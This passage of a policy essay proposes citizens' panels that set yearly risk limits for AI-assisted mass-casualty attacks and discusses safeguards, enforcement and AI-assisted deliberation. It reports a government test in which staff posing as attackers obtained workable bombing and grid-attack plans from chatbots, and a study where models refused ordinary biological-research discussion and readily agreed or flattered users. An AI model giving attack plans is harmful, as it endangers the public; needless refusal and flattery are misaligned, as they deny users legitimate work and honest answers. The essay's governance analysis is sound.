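The legislature should first announce which decision is open and what it will do with the answer. South Korea's government made its promise before it knew the result, which made the promise hard to abandon. The question should let the panel refuse, as the words "if any" did in South Australia. It might read: "What is the highest yearly chance, if any, that you would accept of an attack in which AI helps to kill more than 1,000 people, in return for the benefits described?"

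The question must also specify whose AI systems it covers, since small risks from several companies add up. A safer approach would be for the panel to limit the total risk and a regulator to divide that limit between companies, much as aviation regulators divided theirs between 100 types of system failure.

Organisers would then choose members by lot, without screening out people who know little about AI. A proportionate sample may include very few people from the places where an attack would do the most harm, just as it would have included very few residents near the Korean reactors. Organisers should therefore include extra people from those places and report their answers separately. They would also need a control group.

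Organisers of a worldwide panel could build on existing networks. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance, has been designing a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines, as one option, an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to take on AI questions. That could save the cost of recruiting a new panel each time, but members who joined to discuss climate policy would still need a full briefing on AI.

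Supporters and opponents of a release could each write a chapter of the briefing, as the two sides did in South Korea. The organisers would follow the FDA's advice by giving both the chance of an attack and the chance of avoiding one, and by testing whether members understood both. They could also check whether members' answers change with the size of the risk, as the FDA's obesity survey did.

After deliberating, each member would privately write down a limit, and the organisers would combine the answers. Suppose 30% write 1 in a million, 25% write 1 in 10,000 and 45% write 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 10,000, which would beat either of the other limits in a majority vote if everyone prefers limits closer to their own. The average is about 1 in 2,100, nearly five times as permissive, because the largest numbers dominate it. If one member in a hundred wrote 1 in 10, that would add 1 in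 1,000 to the average but barely affect the median. The organisers should therefore use the median, and publish the full spread of answers so that the views of the strictest 30% stay on record.

### From a limit to a safeguard

Suppose the panel sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) chance per year of an AI-enabled attack that kills over 1,000 people. Experts then estimate that there will be 20 serious attempts a year and that a new model would add 0.00002 to each attempt's chance of success. The added yearly risk is about 20 × 0.00002 = 0.0004. This is four times the limit, even if no other model adds any risk, so safeguards must cut the risk by 75% before release.

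The estimate is the product of two uncertain numbers, so fairly small errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If both numbers are about 3.2 times too low, the true risk is ten times higher than the estimate. Errors of the same size in the other direction would make it ten times lower.

| True risk | Yearly chance | Multiple of the limit | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower than estimated | 0.00004 | 0.4 | None |
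| As estimated | 0.0004 | 4 | 75% |
| Ten times higher than estimated | 0.004 | 40 | 97.5% |

If a company relies on the central estimate and cuts the risk by 75%, the remaining risk will be ten times the limit if the high estimate is correct. If it prepares for the high estimate by cutting the risk by 97.5% and the central estimate is correct, the remaining risk will be a tenth of the limit, but the larger cut may have considerable drawbacks. For instance, a filter that achieves the 97.5% cut might refuse one in 20 legitimate questions from biologists, while one that achieves 75% might refuse one in 200.

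More research may narrow the range, but until it does, the panel should also decide which mistake is worse, because that is a value judgement. It could require the company to meet the limit even if the true risk is at the top of the plausible range, or to be 90% confident of meeting it. Without such a rule, the company can use the low end of the range and still claim to respect the panel's number.

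Even a panel that wanted no extra margin of safety shouldn't automatically use the central estimate, because the high figure raises the average risk far more than the low figure reduces it. If the three figures are equally likely, the average risk is 0.00148, which is nearly 15 times the limit and would have to fall by about 93% to meet it.

The panel would probably need a second limit, because "over 1,000 people" has no upper bound. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people means 0.1 expected deaths a year. The same chance of an attack that kills 10 million means 1,000 expected deaths a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive dealt with large accidents separately from the risk to each person, and the panel could likewise set a much stricter limit for attacks on the scale of a pandemic.

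Engineers would then have to show that the safeguards achieve the required cut, and independent testers should check their work. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office investigation, reported in November, in which staff posed as attackers. Using four leading chatbots, they obtained workable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid, each in under 12 hours. This is a good reason not to accept a company's word that its safeguards stop three-quarters of attackers. It doesn't give the probability that the calculation needs, because a workable plan may not lead to a successful attack.

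### The duty to respond and the later review

The legislature would have perhaps 60 days to adopt the limit or publicly reject it with reasons. NICE gave a reason when it rejected its Citizens Council's view on rescuing people in immediate danger. This duty to respond should bind whoever makes the final decision, since a Berlin minister's promise to "comply or explain" achieved little when coalition partners had not made the same promise. Each company would publish its risk model and the capability threshold it derived from the limit.

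A later panel would review whether the companies and the regulator had kept to the limit. It would have to look at the inputs, such as how many attempts the authorities detected and how often testers got past the safeguards. It couldn't judge by whether an attack had happened, because the chance of a year without an AI-enabled attack of this kind would be 99.99% at the limit and still 99.96% if a company exceeded it fourfold.

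The law could also set conditions for reopening the question. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision might remain binding for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. Another trigger could be a new risk estimate several times higher than the one the panel saw.

### Where the procedure could fail

Some of the evidence would be secret. Intelligence agencies may know how many groups are attempting attacks, and a company can't show 1,000 people how its model helps to make a pathogen. The panel can decide what risk is acceptable without knowing how to make the pathogen, but it needs confidence in the estimate of 20 attempts. Evaluators with security clearance could inspect the evidence and publish a range, and the panel could demand a stricter margin when outsiders can't check the figures. The stricter margin would give companies a reason to disclose more, though neither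 measure would reveal an error that all the cleared experts shared.

A company could easily get around the panel by controlling the estimates. If it persuaded the regulator to assume five attempts a year instead of 20, the added risk in the example would fall to exactly 1 in 10,000 and the model would need no new safeguards. A briefing that exaggerated the benefits could also lead the panel to set a looser limit. Having rival experts write the material helps guard against both problems, as long as the companies don't pay all of them.

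AI may also change too fast for a panel to keep up. Kornbluh cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. If a panel took nine months, as France's climate convention did, the models would make about as much progress in that time as they once made in 18 months. This is a bigger problem for the risk estimate than for the risk limit, because people who would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk may still accept it when a new model arrives. Setting the limit in advance, as Xiyue suggests, means only the experts have to work quickly.

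The limits people set can still become outdated if the benefits or the kinds of harm change. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, one contributor imagines a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s. The assembly might have concluded that air pollution was important and climate change could wait, and people might later have cited that conclusion as a reason not to act. Giving the limits an expiry date would reduce this danger.

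A company could also move its work to a country that doesn't recognise the limit. A legislature could still keep the model out of its own market, but it couldn't stop attackers abroad from using it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggests excluding those who refuse to take part from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for computing power and chips. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, points to the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where a shared deadline pushed companies to replace their refrigerants. Both approaches depend on governments that control chips or large markets, so they would work poorly if the United States or China stayed out.

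The enforcement problem is already visible in the United States. In late September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord described as "morally binding". As Austin explains, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release. They modelled it on American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, which a government agency oversees, but no comparable agency would oversee the AI companies' version. President Trump had earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. An American company that delayed a model to respect a panel's limit might therefore risk punishment from its own government.

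Public support alone hasn't solved this. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Landemore hopes that a global AI constitution written with public input could gain influence like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke though no court enforces it, but concedes that many countries violate the declaration. A risk limit would be even harder to defend this way, because outsiders can often see when a government imprisons its critics but can't see when a company exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000.

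### Using AI to make deliberation cheaper and larger

Landemore would start with a global consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months, because time may be short. People around the world would then discuss the draft online, and national assemblies would eventually feed into a global one. The technology for the first stage exists, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But a survey of people who chose a product would leave out many who bear its risks. The questions Landemore suggests, such as what AI should never be allowed to do, also wouldn't produce a numerical limit.

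AI can help human participants without replacing them. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and that facilitators, venues and payments make larger ones expensive. They want AI to prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions, which costs little per extra person. People would still make the judgements. Meta's 2023 forum already used software to moderate its small groups.

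Summarising is the riskiest of these uses. Enríquez and colleagues accept that AI-written summaries often under-represent minority views and that chatbots tend to flatter users, which can reinforce extreme opinions. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to what participants said and contest it. For a risk threshold, the organisers can avoid part of the problem by publishing each participant's number. They would then need AI summaries only for the reasons behind the numbers, and a group with an unusual reason could write its own paragraph.

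Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well. Many governments could more realistically run and check a 40-person assembly like Snohomish County's than a consultation of millions.

A more radical idea is to have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested this with 746 people. Each person tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. In one, an agent interviewed the person and then negotiated with other agents. In another, the person joined the discussion directly. In the simplest, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the budget.

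Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they rated the agents above the single model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. If people had given the single model 5 out of 10 for satisfaction and direct discussion 6, the agents would have scored about 5.7. This result is encouraging for questions that would otherwise get no public input. But in the direct discussions, each person talked with four AI agents playing other members of the public, so the study didn't compare agents with a human panel. People also changed their views more when they took part themselves, and learning from the discussion is a main purpose of deliberation.

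The agents' influence also depended on factors unrelated to the merits of their views. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent moved the budget closer to its person's wishes if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more than those running on any of the four other models tested. If such agents negotiated a risk limit, people who knew how to instruct them, or who could pay for a better model, would have more say.

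Two other results are worrying for a panel on biological attacks. Anthis and colleagues had to drop 53 discussions because the models refused to discuss biological research. In an earlier set of 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the models agreed at the first opportunity every time. People disagree about such rules, so the quick agreement more likely reflects the models' habits than a compromise the public would accept. The researchers switched to budgets because budgets force participants to give something up. A numerical limit would also force a choice, but they haven't tested one.

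Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could consider private information that companies and governments can't readily share. That might ease the problem of secret evidence, but the people represented couldn't check whether their agents had reacted to it as they themselves would have. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

Simulated participants that represent no actual person are a much weaker substitute. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace genuine participation with an algorithm's version of citizens' voices. When a simulated person accepts a risk, no real person has consented to it. Adding more simulated people doesn't make the answer more reliable. A random sample of 1,000 real people has a margin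 of error of about 3 percentage points. A million simulated people would have almost none, but if the model that generates them overstates people's tolerance for risk, their answers will all tend to share that error.

Simulations could still help organisers find confusing questions before a panel meets. Organisers could also compare simulated limits with those set by a human panel given the same briefing. If the two matched repeatedly, organisers might use simulations to predict when a new model or estimate was likely to change people's minds, and then call the human panel back.
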